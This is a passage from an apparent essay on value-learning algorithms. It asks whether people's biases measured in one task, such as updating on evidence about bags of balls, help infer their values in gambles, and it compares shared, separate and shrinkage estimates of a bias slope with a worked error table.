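None of these experiments tests whether a distortion fitted in one kind of task helps to infer values in another. Shah and colleagues come closest, because their algorithm uses a single model of planning for thousands of grids, but all the grids pose the same kind of problem. They call the assumption that bias is constant across tasks very strong, and think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

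Someone building such an algorithm has three options. It can use one fixed distortion for every task, estimate a separate distortion for each task, or start from a shared distortion and let data from each task override it. Suppose the algorithm has measured a person's slope in one task very precisely and now needs the slope for gambles. Suppose also that a person's slopes in the two tasks typically differ by 0.2. A few gambles give an estimate with a standard error of 0.4, and 16 times as many reduce this to 0.1. The typical errors are then:

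| Approach | After a few gambles | After 16 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shared slope | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separate slope | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Shared slope that data can override | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The last approach takes a weighted average of the shared slope and the estimate from the gambles. The gambles get a weight of 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.4²), or 20%, at first and 80% later. This beats both alternatives if the algorithm uses the right value for how much slopes differ between tasks. If that value is too low, its estimate will stay too close to the shared slope even when the gambles contradict it.

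On current evidence, though, an algorithm should probably start from how most people behave in the same task and then adjust to the individual, rather than start from the person's slope in another task. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable correlation between people's slopes for gambles and for dots. They could have missed a correlation of 0.2, but with a correlation that low, knowing someone's slope for dots would reduce the uncertainty about their slope for gambles by only 2%, compared with knowing just the population's average slope for gambles. Even a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it by only 29%. The correlation between gambling and updating could be higher, in which case a person's answers about bags of balls would be more useful.

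Researchers could test this with real people by assigning them values. For example, each participant could gamble for coloured tokens worth amounts of money that the participant knows but the algorithm doesn't. The algorithm would estimate these amounts from a few gambles, starting either from the average curve for gambles or from a curve fitted to the participant's answers about bags of balls. If the second method came closer to the true amounts, it would be worth measuring people's errors about evidence to learn what they want, even if their two curves weren't identical.
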